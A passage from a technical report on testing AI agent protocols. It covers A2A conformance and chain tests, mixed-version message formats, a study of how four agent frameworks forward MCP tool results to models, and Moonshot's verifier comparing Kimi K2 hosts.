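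Zheng and Zhang also modeled combinations of protocols, such as MCP and A2A joined by a program that passes data between them. Across five combinations, 20 of 21 conditions failed, and an analysis of one protocol alone would have shown none of these failures. Zheng and Zhang again chose the conditions themselves. No specification covers the program that joins the protocols, so a conformance test has no rule to apply to it, and only a test of the combined system can show how it behaves.

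## A2A: a compliance kit, a chain of agents and mixed versions

The A2A project maintains two test programs for its SDKs. The Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK) is a conformance suite, much like MCP's. The Integration Test Kit (ITK) is an interoperability test that sends one instruction through a chain of agents. Both became more important when A2A moved from version 0.3 to 1.0 in March 2026, because the new version changed the format of messages and Agent Cards.

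### Tests that depend on the Agent Card

To use the TCK, a developer starts an agent built on the SDK and gives the kit its address. The kit looks for the Agent Card at a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A field called `supportedInterfaces` lists each transport the agent offers, and the kit runs its tests over those. SkillsMP's *run-tck*, a copy of the kit's guide for SDK developers, gives three levels of requirement:

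| Level | What the kit does |
|---|---|
| MUST | Counts a failure against the agent's compatibility |
| SHOULD | Reports a failure but doesn't count it |
| MAY | Skips the test if the Agent Card doesn't declare the capability |

Skipping some tests makes sense, since an agent without streaming can't pass a streaming test. But the agent's developer writes the card, and so has some control over which tests the agent faces. An agent with faulty streaming can get a clean report if its card doesn't declare streaming. That does little harm, because a client that reads the card won't try to stream. Declaring a feature that doesn't work is worse. *a2a-compliance* (UltraSkye, 2026), an independent tool that checks agents already in use, treats some optional requirements as mandatory once the card declares the capability.

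A2A's three transports are JSON-RPC, gRPC (a system for calling procedures in other programs with compact binary messages) and ordinary web requests with JSON. The specification requires them to be functionally equivalent. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists the corresponding operations, of which these are three:

| Operation | JSON-RPC and gRPC method | Web request |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | `SendMessage` | `POST /message:send` |
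| Read a task | `GetTask` | `GET /tasks/{id}` |
| Cancel a task | `CancelTask` | `POST /tasks/{id}:cancel` |

The TCK reports each requirement's result separately for each transport. If an agent handles a cancellation correctly over JSON-RPC but not over gRPC, the developer can see this and look for the fault in the gRPC code. Comparing the results across the three transports amounts to a small differential test within one agent. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness if the transports share code, as in a sample agent that the Agentic AI Foundation reproduces, where one handler answers all three.

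SDK developers have published few results. In January 2026, ishymko (2026), a member of the A2A project, added the TCK to the Python SDK's automatic checks, but only for JSON-RPC, because "GRPC and REST fail at the moment" (REST here means the web requests). An Elixir SDK, *a2a elixir*, runs the TCK on every proposed code change but supports only JSON-RPC and version 0.3. Neither source gives a pass rate like those the MCP project uses for its tiers.

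### One instruction, many agents

The ITK tests whether agents built on different SDKs and versions can pass a message along. a2aproject's *ITK* (2026) describes a run as follows:

1. The test runner starts several agents and prepares a nested instruction. The outer layer tells one agent whom to call and contains the instruction for the next agent, which contains another, and so on.
2. The runner sends the whole instruction to the first agent over JSON-RPC.
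3. That agent reads the outer layer, fetches the next agent's card, and forwards the rest over the transport that the scenario prescribes.
4. Each agent does the same until no instructions remain.
5. The replies travel back through the chain. The first agent returns a trace of the route, and the runner checks it.

By default, every agent has to call every other agent once. With n agents this makes n(n − 1) calls, since A calling B and B calling A are different tests. The runner arranges them into a single round trip that uses each connection exactly once, known in mathematics as an Eulerian circuit. Such a route always exists here because every agent has as many incoming connections as outgoing ones. For the development version of an SDK ("current") and two released versions, it could look like this:

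```
current → Python 1.0 → current → Go 0.3 → Python 1.0 → Go 0.3 → current
```

Five agents would need 20 calls. The runner can repeat the trip over each transport, with or without streaming. In one variant, the agents also send updates to a separate notification server, and the runner reads the trace from that server. In another, a client disconnects from a task, reconnects and cancels it.

A matrix like the QUIC teams' would cover the same six connections, but each test would end when the client had its reply. In the chain, an agent also has to forward what it received. The Go 0.3 agent gets a message from the development version, passes the rest of it to an agent on 1.0, and then returns the answer. If it loses part of the message, the chain breaks, even though each exchange might work when tested alone. Calls also overlap in the chain. The first agent in the example receives two more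 calls while it waits for the answer to its own first call, so a server that mixes up two open tasks could fail. A test with one call at a time would not create this overlap.

These advantages follow from the design, but the project's description lists no faults that only the chain revealed. The chain makes faults harder to locate, because one broken connection stops everything after it. To locate a fault, testers can have the runner repeat the test on single connections or smaller groups.

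In May 2026 the ITK included released versions of only the Python and Go SDKs. It could also run a development version of the TypeScript SDK, but it had only placeholders for the Java and .NET SDKs and nothing for the Rust SDK. The ITK did not yet test error handling or check messages against the schema, though both were planned. Two SDKs that made the same formatting mistake could therefore exchange faulty messages and still pass.

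Each SDK's maintainers write its ITK agent as a small program that parses the instruction and carries it out without a language model. This makes failures much easier to reproduce and trace to an SDK, but the test covers only part of what happens in a real chain, where a model may read a message and write a new one for the next agent. For example, the ITK can test whether the words "500 cents" arrive unchanged, but not whether an agent that receives them will ask the next agent to pay €5.

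### From "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING"

Version 1.0 defines A2A's messages in Protocol Buffers, Google's notation for structured data, and adopts the JSON format that goes with it. As *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains, this format is the reason for the new spelling of fixed values such as task states. Here is a constructed status report in version 0.3, slightly simplified:

```json
{
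  "state": "working",
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-12",
    "role": "agent",
    "parts": [{ "kind": "text", "text": "Checking the invoice" }]
  }
}
```

In version 1.0 it becomes:

```json
{
  "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING",
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-12",
    "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Checking the invoice" }]
  }
}
```

The `kind` field used to identify the type of content. Now the name of the field that holds the content (`text`, `raw`, `url` or `data`) does this. A developer who wrote a simple client for version 0.3 might have used code like this:

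```python
for part in message["parts"]:
    if part.get("kind") == "text":
        show(part["text"])

finished = status["state"] == "completed"
```

If this client receives a 1.0 message, the `if` condition is never true, so the client shows nothing and reports no error. When the task ends, its state is `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, which the client doesn't recognize, so it keeps waiting. An equally simple client for 1.0 would look for a field called `text` and for the new state. The four combinations then work out as follows:

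| Payload | Parser | Text of the message | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Shown | Recognized |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | Shown | Not recognized, client keeps waiting |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Lost | Not recognized, client keeps waiting |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Shown | Recognized |

Both mixed combinations fail silently. The failure is easier to miss when a new parser reads an old payload, because the text arrives and a tester may look no further. Strict parsers would report both failures as errors. A 0.3 parser can reject a part without `kind`, which Clix lists as a required field in that version, and a 1.0 parser can reject a state it doesn't know. Thomson and Schinazi recommend this kind of strictness, which they call "virtuous intolerance".

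The official Python SDK does fail loudly, at least in the tests by Olejniczak (2026), in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*. Olejniczak, an engineer at Google Cloud, ran clients on both versions against three servers. The 1.0 SDK has a compatibility mode for older clients, which is off by default:

| | Server 0.3 | Server 1.0, compatibility off | Server 1.0, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client 0.3** | Works | Fails | Works |
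| **Client 1.0** | Works | Works | Works |

In the one failure, the client fetched the Agent Card, couldn't find the server's address where version 0.3 puts it, and stopped with an error before sending a message. An old client's developer would notice the error immediately, but the server's developer, who upgraded without changing a setting, might not.

The five successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test agent returns the same reply whatever it receives. Olejniczak's client asked what role agent protocols would play in the economy, and the server replied "Hello from A2A Agent". It would have replied the same way if the compatibility mode had lost the text of the question. The ITK is stricter in this respect, since an agent can't forward an instruction it has lost.

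Silent failures are more likely in programs that receive A2A data without requesting it. An old client that sends a JSON-RPC request to a new server that lacks the compatibility mode should get an error, because the method `message/send` is now called `SendMessage`. But a program that only receives notifications, or a dashboard that displays stored tasks, may never read an Agent Card or call a method. Copies of cards can also become outdated. Google's Gemini Enterprise platform keeps its own copy of each registered agent's card, and Olejniczak warns that developers have to update that copy after enabling the compatibility mode.

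The old format won't disappear quickly. The JavaScript SDK reached a stable 1.0 release on July 22, 2026, four months after the specification, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Java SDK's developers deliberately left 0.3 compatibility out of their first 1.0 alpha, Quarkus reported. Cloud providers' guides also differ. AWS shows a request in the older format, with `kind`. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* uses the new `ROLE_USER` but puts the text in a field called `content`, so a parser that expects `parts` would not find it.

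### Do public agents follow the protocol?

UltraSkye says A2A's maintainers found that compliance among real-world endpoints is near zero, and cites issue 1755 in the project's public repository. It presents this claim as the reason for using the a2a-compliance tool. The claim may be true, but UltraSkye gives no figure, method or number of endpoints, so it isn't a measurement.

*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a better-documented attempt. Kin Lane, who runs the consultancy API Evangelist, requested an Agent Card from each of 22,341 web hosts in a catalog of APIs, trying both the current path and the one used before version 0.3. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 (about 0.3 percent) had a card. Lane reports that 10 of these cards passed every structural check for version 1.0, 14 came close, and 41 failed.

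The number of cards is more reliable than the grades, because the checks seem to have mixed up version 1.0 with an earlier one. Lane counts it as an error if a card contains `supportedInterfaces` instead of `additionalInterfaces`, but `supportedInterfaces` is the correct field in 1.0. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists it among the fields of a 1.0 card, and the TCK requires it. Lane also faults eight cards for having no `url` and 40 for having no `protocolVersion`, although 1.0 moved both fields into the `supportedInterfaces` list. One of the ten cards that passed declares a `preferredTransport`, which 1.0 dropped. Some of the 41 failures may therefore be correct 1.0 cards, and some of the ten passes may be cards that a 1.0 client can't use.

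Other results don't depend on this mistake. Twelve cards had something other than a list under `skills`, which is wrong in both versions. Fifteen were at the old path, where a client that follows the current specification won't look.

API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a longer, AI-generated report on the same 65 cards, adds that organizations with better API practices were more likely to get the card wrong. Its explanation is that they published early and have received no feedback since. But if those organizations were also quicker to adopt 1.0, a checker that penalizes 1.0 cards would produce the same pattern.

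A valid card doesn't show that the agent behind it works, and fewer people have tested that. *An Agent Found Me* (Bob, 2026) reports that agents from AI Village, a project that runs AI agents in public, tried to contact ten other agents and reached none. Four required a key, one required payment or a wallet signature, and one accepted only approved addresses. Three returned "not found", and one didn't recognize the method. A2A allows agents to turn strangers away, so at most the last four failures suggest a fault in the protocol or its use. The existing evidence supports the claim that few public websites have an Agent Card, but it doesn't give a usable compliance rate for agents that have one.

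### Hackathons for agent protocols

The IETF, where the QUIC teams held their events, has included agent protocols in its recent hackathons. Developers write and test code at these hackathons before an IETF meeting. In July 2025, organizers invited people to join a hackathon on agent protocol security at the Madrid meeting, and Elias (2025) was among those who replied on the mailing list.

The IETF listed at least five agent projects for the March 2026 hackathon in Shenzhen. Huawei engineers led one in which agents look for tasks people have posted, and another in which an agent gives a second agent only the context the second one needs. China Telecom engineers led a framework for agents that help run a network. They also led a gateway where agents register and communicate, with a partner from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Researchers from that university and Tsinghua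 University planned another gateway, which would choose each message's recipient based on what the message means.

In each of these projects, one or two organizations planned to demonstrate their own proposal. The QUIC teams ran independently written implementations of a shared specification against each other, but none of these projects planned to do so. The plans also don't specify how to judge whether a language model has understood a message, even though two of the projects aimed to reduce how many tokens (the units of text that models process) agents use.

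For the IETF hackathon in Vienna in July 2026, a team from Nankai University proposed an interoperability demonstration of the Agent Transfer Protocol, which would carry messages between agents in different organizations, much like email. Another project would test whether an agent has valid permission for a payment before the payment goes through. It used only synthetic data, including two payments in euros, and no live payment system. Developers of NTPv5, a new version of the protocol that synchronizes computer clocks, planned to test different implementations against each other at the same hackathon.

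These are plans, and they give no results. The closest parallel to the QUIC events is still the OpenID Foundation's exercise for MCP-based agents.

The IETF may take on a larger role. On July 23, participants met in Vienna to discuss forming a working group on agent communication, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). The group would define building blocks that let AI agents work together across the internet. The organizers' slides for the session leave A2A and MCP to the Linux Foundation and note that the group can coordinate with that work but "cannot direct it". The A2A project itself would therefore probably have to organize any A2A event on the scale of QUIC's.

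## One valid tool result in four agent frameworks

After an MCP client SDK decodes a valid tool result, an agent framework prepares it for a model. A2A's chain test, which runs without a language model, doesn't cover this step, and neither does the MCP suite, which checks only the messages between client and server. Patodiya tested it by giving the same 18 tool results to four Python frameworks: OpenAI Agents, LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Microsoft Agent Framework. In 13 cases, one framework kept information that a program might need while another lost or changed it.

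### From the server's message to the model request

Besides `content` and `structuredContent`, an MCP tool result can carry an `isError` marker and metadata. A framework can keep these apart, merge them into text, or drop some of them. To find out where a change happens, Patodiya looked for the result at five points:

| Point | What a tester finds there |
|---|---|
| Server's message | The original result |
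| Decoded object | The output of the official Python SDK |
| Application | What the framework gives to the developer's own code |
| Model interface | What the framework gives to the component that talks to models |
| Provider request | The request to the company that hosts the model |

Only OpenAI Agents exposes all five as a sequence. Google's and Microsoft's frameworks don't expose the decoded object, so if something is missing at the application, the change could have happened anywhere between the server's message and the application. LangChain's adapter has no provider request of its own. Patodiya captured the other frameworks' requests locally and never sent them to a model, so the study shows what the frameworks prepare for a model, but not what a provider would finally give the model or how the model would respond.

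The 18 results are fixtures, or inputs prepared for a test. Four vary the structured data (missing, filled, empty, or a value such as zero or false), two have an explicit error marker, and eight have text, links, files, images or audio. The remaining four cover special situations and don't count toward the 13. Each framework processed each fixture three times in a fresh process, which gave 216 runs, and the repetitions always matched. This part of an agent is deterministic, so even a single difference between two frameworks isn't due to chance.

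A difference may still be harmless, so Patodiya wrote down what a consumer, meaning a program that later reads the result, needs to find and where it looks:

- Structured data must arrive in its own field with the right value and type. The consumer must be able to tell a missing field from one that is null or empty.
- A result must be explicitly marked as a success or an error. (This is stricter than MCP, which treats a result without a marker as a success.)
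- Rich content must keep its type, content, address, order, descriptions and metadata.

Patodiya devised these requirements, which serve as the test oracle, and a framework can fail all of them without violating MCP. Existing programs depend on parts of them, though. The code editor VS Code uses a resource's address and type to decide how to read it, and the MCP Inspector, a debugging tool, displays structured data in a separate section. But VS Code deliberately turns structured data into text for the model, so it doesn't need a separate field there.

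### Where the frameworks differ

Patodiya counts a divergence when one framework meets a requirement for a fixture and another fails it at the same point. A fixture counts once per requirement, even if the difference appears at several points:

| Requirement | Fixtures | Divergences | Appearances across all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Error marker | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Rich content | 8 | 7 | 21 |
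| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **38** |

Plain text was the only one of the 14 fixtures that every framework handled correctly. Patodiya designed the fixtures to test distinctions that a framework might lose, so this doesn't mean that 13 of 14 tool results go wrong in practice. The other 13 fixtures also don't each reveal a separate bug, since one design decision can affect several of them.

The scores for structured data and rich content vary widely:

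| Framework | Structured data: application | Structured data: model interface | Structured data: provider request | Rich content: every available point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| LangChain | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Not applicable | 1 of 8 |
| Microsoft | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 |

LangChain and OpenAI Agents keep structured data for the developer's code but send only text to the model. At the model interface, they pass only the fixture without structured data, because it has none to lose. Microsoft's framework converts the structured data to JSON and appends it to the text.

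The frameworks also treat errors differently. Google's and LangChain's preserve the error marker. OpenAI Agents keeps it for the application but not for the model, and Microsoft's framework marks an error at the application and the model interface but not in the provider request. If a payment fails and the result's text is only "Account 1234", a model that doesn't receive the marker can't reliably tell that the payment failed.

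In the rich-content tests, one fixture contained a text file and its address. Microsoft's framework passed on the text but lost the address and the fact that the text came from a file. A model can still read the text, but a program can't use the result to fetch the file again. LangChain's adapter failed to process the audio fixture, which Patodiya recorded as a failed execution rather than a failed requirement.

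Google's perfect score is partly due to the test, which compares everything with the original result. This favors Google's framework because it passes on the decoded result almost unchanged, as a dictionary with the original fields. Google's framework also benefits from the Gemini interface, which accepts an object as a tool's result. The OpenAI interface that the OpenAI and Microsoft frameworks use accepts text or typed content and has no separate field for structured data, so those two frameworks could not have met the requirement at the provider request for any fixture that contained structured data.

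### A missing field or a null

OpenAI Agents failed seven of the eight rich-content fixtures, mostly because of fields that contained nothing. Suppose a server returns a link to an invoice (a constructed example):

```json
{ "type": "resource_link", "uri": "file:///invoice.pdf", "name": "Invoice" }
```

MCP lets the server leave out a description. OpenAI Agents adds such optional fields and sets them to null:

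```json
{
  "type": "resource_link",
  "uri": "file:///invoice.pdf",
  "name": "Invoice",
  "description": null,
  "mimeType": null
}
```

The two versions are equivalent for a program that displays the link. But a program that updates a stored record might keep the old description if given the first version and erase it if given the second. The strict requirement treats the two versions as different, so OpenAI Agents fails it.

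Patodiya then repeated the comparison with a rule that treats a missing optional field as null. The framework's score rose from 1 of 8 to 7 of 8 at all three points. The remaining fixture still failed because it had lost annotations and metadata that contained actual values. No other framework's score changed.

The number of divergences also stayed at 13, because LangChain and Microsoft still failed where Google passed. The total therefore did not reflect a large change in OpenAI's results, so anyone comparing frameworks needs the individual scores too.

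The number of divergences also depends on which frameworks are compared. Under the strict rule, only Google's framework passed the seven difficult rich-content fixtures. Without it, only six of the 13 divergences remain, because the other three frameworks all fail those seven. A differential test that compared only their verdicts would miss these shared failures. Checking the results against the written requirements still reveals them, just as Brubaker and colleagues used the rule in the standard to see that a majority of certificate libraries was wrong. Under the lenient rule for nulls, OpenAI Agents passes six of the seven fixtures, so 12 divergences remain without Google's framework.

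### One result, two decisions

In fixture C04, the two forms of a result contradict each other. Simplified, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "{\"decision\": \"allow\"}" }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "decision": "deny" }
}
```

The message is valid even though it doesn't follow MCP's recommendation that a server repeat its structured data as text, because the schema doesn't require the two forms to match. A framework may forward either form or both.

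Patodiya tested the default settings and, for two frameworks, a documented alternative. OpenAI Agents has an option called `use_structured_content`, and LangChain has an interceptor, a hook that can change a result on its way through. The last column below shows what a simple program would get if it used a structured field where one exists and otherwise parsed the text as JSON:

| Framework and setting | What reaches the model interface | What the program reads |
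|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents, default | "allow" as text | allow |
| OpenAI Agents, structured output on | "deny" as text | deny |
| LangChain, default | "allow" as text | allow |
| LangChain, interceptor | Both as text | Ambiguous |
| Google ADK, default | Both, in separate fields | deny |
| Microsoft, default | Both as text | Ambiguous |

Patodiya doesn't describe Microsoft's result for this fixture, so the last row is inferred from how the framework appends structured data to the text. It fits the published totals.

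The study counts "allow" as wrong because it uses the structured field as the reference. That is reasonable for a field meant for programs, but a server's developer could have updated the text and not the field. LangChain's interceptor makes the conflict visible, so an application could stop and ask a person. With the default setting, neither the application's parser nor the model would receive the "deny".

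The alternative settings didn't restore a separate structured field in any of the 18 comparisons (six fixtures at three points). In 12 of them, the setting also changed the text so that it no longer met a requirement it had met before, such as having the same number of text items in the same order. A developer who turns on such a setting to get structured data should therefore check that the program's existing text display still works.

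*Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of source code from June 2026, found similar variety in a larger group. It sorted 19 paths in 18 open-source clients by what they forward to the model when a result has both forms:

| What the client forwards | Client paths | What the model would receive from C04 |
|---|---|---|
| Only `content` | 10 | allow |
| `structuredContent` in place of the text | 4 | deny |
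| Both | 5 | allow and deny |

The survey didn't test C04, so the last column is inferred from the survey's categories. One of the five clients in the last row falls back on structured data when there is no text, but forwards both when both are present.

Microsoft Agent Framework appears twice in the survey because its Python version forwarded only `content`, while its .NET version forwarded both `content` and structured data. When Patodiya later tested the Python version, it added the structured data to the text. In August a user reported that this version returned the output twice when a result had both. A framework's behavior can change within a few months, so these results apply only to the versions tested.

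Few servers currently seem to send both forms. A companion survey, also titled *Structured Content vs Content*, examined 22 popular servers and found that 18 send only `content`. These servers can't cause a conflict like the one in C04, but their clients get no structured field. Ten of the 18 turn their data into ordinary text or a format such as Markdown, so a program can't recover it just by parsing JSON.

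### What a program gains and risks by parsing the text

Structured data often survives only as text, so a developer may try to parse the text. Patodiya compared two programs that read the captured results. One read only the structured field. The other read that field first and, if it was missing, tried to parse the text as JSON. It rejected JSON with repeated names, so it avoided cases where two parsers read different amounts from one payment.

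Both programs read six fixtures at 16 combinations of framework, setting and observation point, which makes 96 attempts:

| Outcome | Structured field only | Field, then JSON text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, including correctly finding nothing | 49 | 74 |
| Required value missing | 45 | 1 |
| Wrong value | 0 | 5 |
| Value returned although the original had no structured field | 2 | 9 |
| Several conflicting values | 0 | 3 |
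| Text impossible to parse | 0 | 4 |

Parsing the text raised the number of correct readings from 49 to 74, but it also raised the number of errors that a program can't detect from two to 14. The first program's two errors were both nulls that OpenAI Agents had put in place of a missing field. Of the second program's 14 errors, five were wrong values and nine were values that the server had never put in a structured field.

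In return, failures that a program can detect fell from 45 to eight. That may be a good tradeoff for a weather display, but a program that approves payments should probably stop when the field is missing, because a delay does less harm than acting on "allow" when the server sent "deny".

With the alternative settings, the second program read more of the six fixtures correctly at the model interface. OpenAI's option raised the number from three to five, and LangChain's interceptor raised it from four to five. All the gains came from the two special cases, C04 and a result with structured data but no text.

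Patodiya designed this comparison after seeing the main results and used the same recordings. The 96 attempts also include several views of the same object, so 74 of 96 is not an estimate of how often parsing would work elsewhere.

### Testing the oracle

A mistake in an oracle can hide the faults it should detect. Patodiya's oracle passed the 48 cases used during its development, but this was weak evidence that it was correct, because Patodiya had written the cases and the oracle together. So Patodiya prepared 24 new cases. Twelve contained an injected fault, a deliberate change that broke a requirement. The other twelve changed only how the information was represented, and the oracle was supposed to accept them.

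It accepted all twelve harmless changes but missed one of the faults. The fault swapped the texts of two files and left everything else in place. In this constructed example, each file has an address and a text:

| | Original | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice-a` | Pay €5 | Pay €500 |
| `invoice-b` | Pay €500 | Pay €5 |

The rich-content check compared the types, addresses and order of the files, which were still correct, but not the exact text. It therefore passed a result in which the two invoices' amounts were swapped. A separate check on plain content detected the change but didn't count toward the main results.

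Patodiya changed the oracle to compare everything the requirement mentions, and wrote another 24 cases with new values and new kinds of change. The new oracle classified all 24 correctly. The old one missed a fault in this set too, so the new cases could expose the original weakness.

The old oracle found 11 divergences, and the repaired one found two more, both in rich content. The repair also removed a result that had favored OpenAI, because a file that had seemed to reach the provider request intact did not meet the full requirement.

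None of the harmless changes in either validation set tested whether the oracle raises false alarms about structured data or error markers. Of the twelve in each set, eleven tested the check on plain content and one tested the check on rich content. Patodiya alone wrote the requirements, the fixtures and both sets of validation cases, so a mistaken assumption could affect all of them.

Two simpler oracles did worse on the development cases. One only checked that the result was valid, and it missed all 36 faults because every altered result was still a valid message. The other searched for the expected values anywhere in the result. It caught 24 of the faults but rejected three of the twelve harmless changes. A search like this can find the right value in a place the consumer never reads, and it can fail to recognize the same image in a different encoding.

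Framework developers can use the method without a language model. They save a result such as C04, pass it through the framework, and check that the necessary information is still present at a named interface. If a new release changes the outcome, the test fails before an application depends on the new behavior.

### No agreed contract yet

Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced a new roadmap on August 22, acknowledges that MCP's result handling "falls a bit short" because a server's developer can't know which form of a result a client will show the model. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 16 adds that returning both forms has confused server and client developers and "produced diverging implementations". The project plans to redesign the tool call so that all forms of a result preserve the same information. The working group responsible was still being set up.

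An earlier attempt, SEP-2200, proposed guidance on which parts of a result should be visible to whom. Its pull request opened on February 3, 2026 and closed unmerged on May 25. The November roadmap still refers to the confusion that SEP-2200 described. The specification already lets servers annotate content with its intended audience and priority, which is one possible remedy. But most implementers haven't adopted these annotations, and the maintainers are considering whether to drop them.

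A newer proposal, SEP-3279, would replace `content` and `structuredContent` with variants for different audiences, which the client and server would negotiate. According to Patodiya, it was open on September 13 and aimed at a revision planned for December 2026. The project has since moved that release to March 30, 2027. By late November, neither SEP-2200 nor SEP-3279 was in the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, and the protocol's list of changes for the next revision included nothing about the shape of tool results.

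An older open proposal such as SEP-3279 needs a place in the review queue and a sponsor from a working group or the Core Maintainers before its next formal review. The review window for the March release closes in mid-January.

All four frameworks in the study used the November 2025 revision of MCP. The July 2026 revision kept the two competing forms and added an interim result type, `input_required`, for calls that need more information to finish. Patodiya didn't test how frameworks handle this type.

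## Kimi K2: checking whether different hosts serve the same model

Patodiya's recordings end with the request that an agent framework prepares for a model provider. The provider's software still has to turn that request into text for the model and turn the model's output back into a tool call. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), many companies can run the model and sell access to it under the same name. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 such hosts for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

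Moonshot had already found that an earlier model, Kimi K2, performed inconsistently across hosts. In 2025 it published the K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends fixed prompts to a host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. The test is meant to help customers choose a host by performance, not only by cost and speed (Moonshot AI, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025).

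The MCP suite can fail an SDK for one wrong error code, but a hosted model can respond differently to the same request each time, so the verifier has to count results over thousands of prompts.

### What a host adds to the weights

A tool call passes through four steps on a host's computers:

1. A chat template turns the conversation and the tool definitions into one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins.
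2. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Hosts often use quantized weights, which they have rounded to fewer bits to save memory and time.
3. The host's software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors likely tokens.
4. A parser finds the tool call in the finished text and returns it as JSON.

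Hosts can differ at every step. Baseten, which hosts models, explains in *Tool Calling in Inference* that quantization (rounding a model's numbers) usually relies on sample texts such as news articles. These rarely contain tool calls, so the quantized model may get worse at making them. But the original model may already be quantized. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, that version of the model uses 4-bit numbers natively.

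Some hosts also restrict the third step through constrained decoding, which rules out every token that would break the required format. Moonshot's own service does this with a component called the Enforcer, which isn't part of the published weights.

### Two measures

The verifier has 4,000 prompts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the manual for an evaluation toolkit that includes a version of the test, describes the 2,000 that Moonshot has published for K2 Thinking. Each contains a conversation, the tools available at that point, and a record of what the official service did next. In one, a user discusses poetry and phone wallpapers with an assistant that has a search tool and a tool for fetching web pages. The official service replied without using either, so the record contains `"should_call_tool": false`. This field records whether the official service called a tool, not whether a search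 would have helped.

The first measure, trigger similarity, compares when the host and the official service call a tool. It uses three counts: prompts where both made a call (TP), where only the host did (FP), and where only the official service did (FN).

```
precision          = TP / (TP + FP)
recall             = TP / (TP + FN)
trigger similarity = F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)
```

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. The second measure concerns the calls themselves:

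```
schema accuracy = valid calls by the host / all calls by the host
```

Schema accuracy is a conformance test that uses the tool's schema as its oracle. Trigger similarity is closer to a differential test that uses one program as the reference.

Neither measure compares a call's arguments with those from the official service, so a host could score perfectly while the model searches for the wrong thing. The schemas also leave out some of the tools' rules. For example, the search tool's description allows at most five queries, but its schema sets no maximum, so a call with six would count as valid.

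### Three faults in vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running the verifier on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. On Moonshot's own service, the 4,000 prompts had led to 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. On vLLM, the same version of Kimi K2 made 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. The engineer found three causes.

The first was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. Kimi's template adds this marker, which opens the assistant's turn, if the calling program sets `add_generation_prompt`. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the parameters that a template function names explicitly. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra parameters, so vLLM dropped it without reporting an error. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to the user. To locate the fault, the engineer built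 the prompt separately and sent it to a lower-level interface that doesn't apply a template, and most of the failures disappeared.

The second cause affected conversations with earlier tool calls that had no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template expected plain text and copied the list into the prompt as if it were part of the conversation:

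```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

This error occurred because two programs on the same host interpreted data differently. The customer's request was valid, and a test of the messages between customer and host would not show what went wrong between the two programs.

The third cause was vLLM's parser. Kimi's tool-call identifiers have the form `functions.search:2`, and the parser looked for the tool's name after the dot. When a conversation contained identifiers from other systems, such as `search:0`, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The parser then found no dot, failed, and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming all earlier identifiers before the model receives them. That helps its customers, but it also hides the nonstandard identifiers from them until they switch hosts, much like the tolerant receivers that Thomson and Schinazi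 warn about.

Moonshot corrected the template, the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, and a new run gave much better results:

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |
| Trigger similarity | Reference | At most 33% | 84% |

The account doesn't give the two percentages for the first run, but they follow from its counts. (It also puts the valid calls after the repair at 971 in one place and 1,007 in another.) The published precision of 81.96 percent and recall of 85.24 percent make it possible to reconstruct the counts behind the final similarity score:

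| | Official service called a tool | Official service didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **vLLM called a tool** | 1,086 | 239 |
| **vLLM didn't** | 188 | About 2,480 |

Schema accuracy fell from 88 to 76 percent, even though the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. The measure doesn't count calls that a host fails to make, so a host whose only call in 4,000 prompts was valid would score 100 percent. Schema accuracy is therefore useful only alongside trigger similarity or the number of calls.

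The engineer found that the model on vLLM sometimes called tools that the current request didn't include, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's Enforcer makes such calls impossible, and vLLM had no equivalent. So a host can run the published weights with a correct template and still perform much worse than the official service.

### The results of November 2025

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports tests of the K2 Thinking model on November 15, 2025, at temperature 1. These are ten of its rows, two of them for open-source serving programs (SGLang and vLLM) rather than companies:

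| Service | Tool calls | Valid | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100% |
| InfiniAI | 1,827 | 1,825 | 99.89% |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 2,097 | 98.96% |
| GMICloud | 1,850 | 1,775 | 95.95% |
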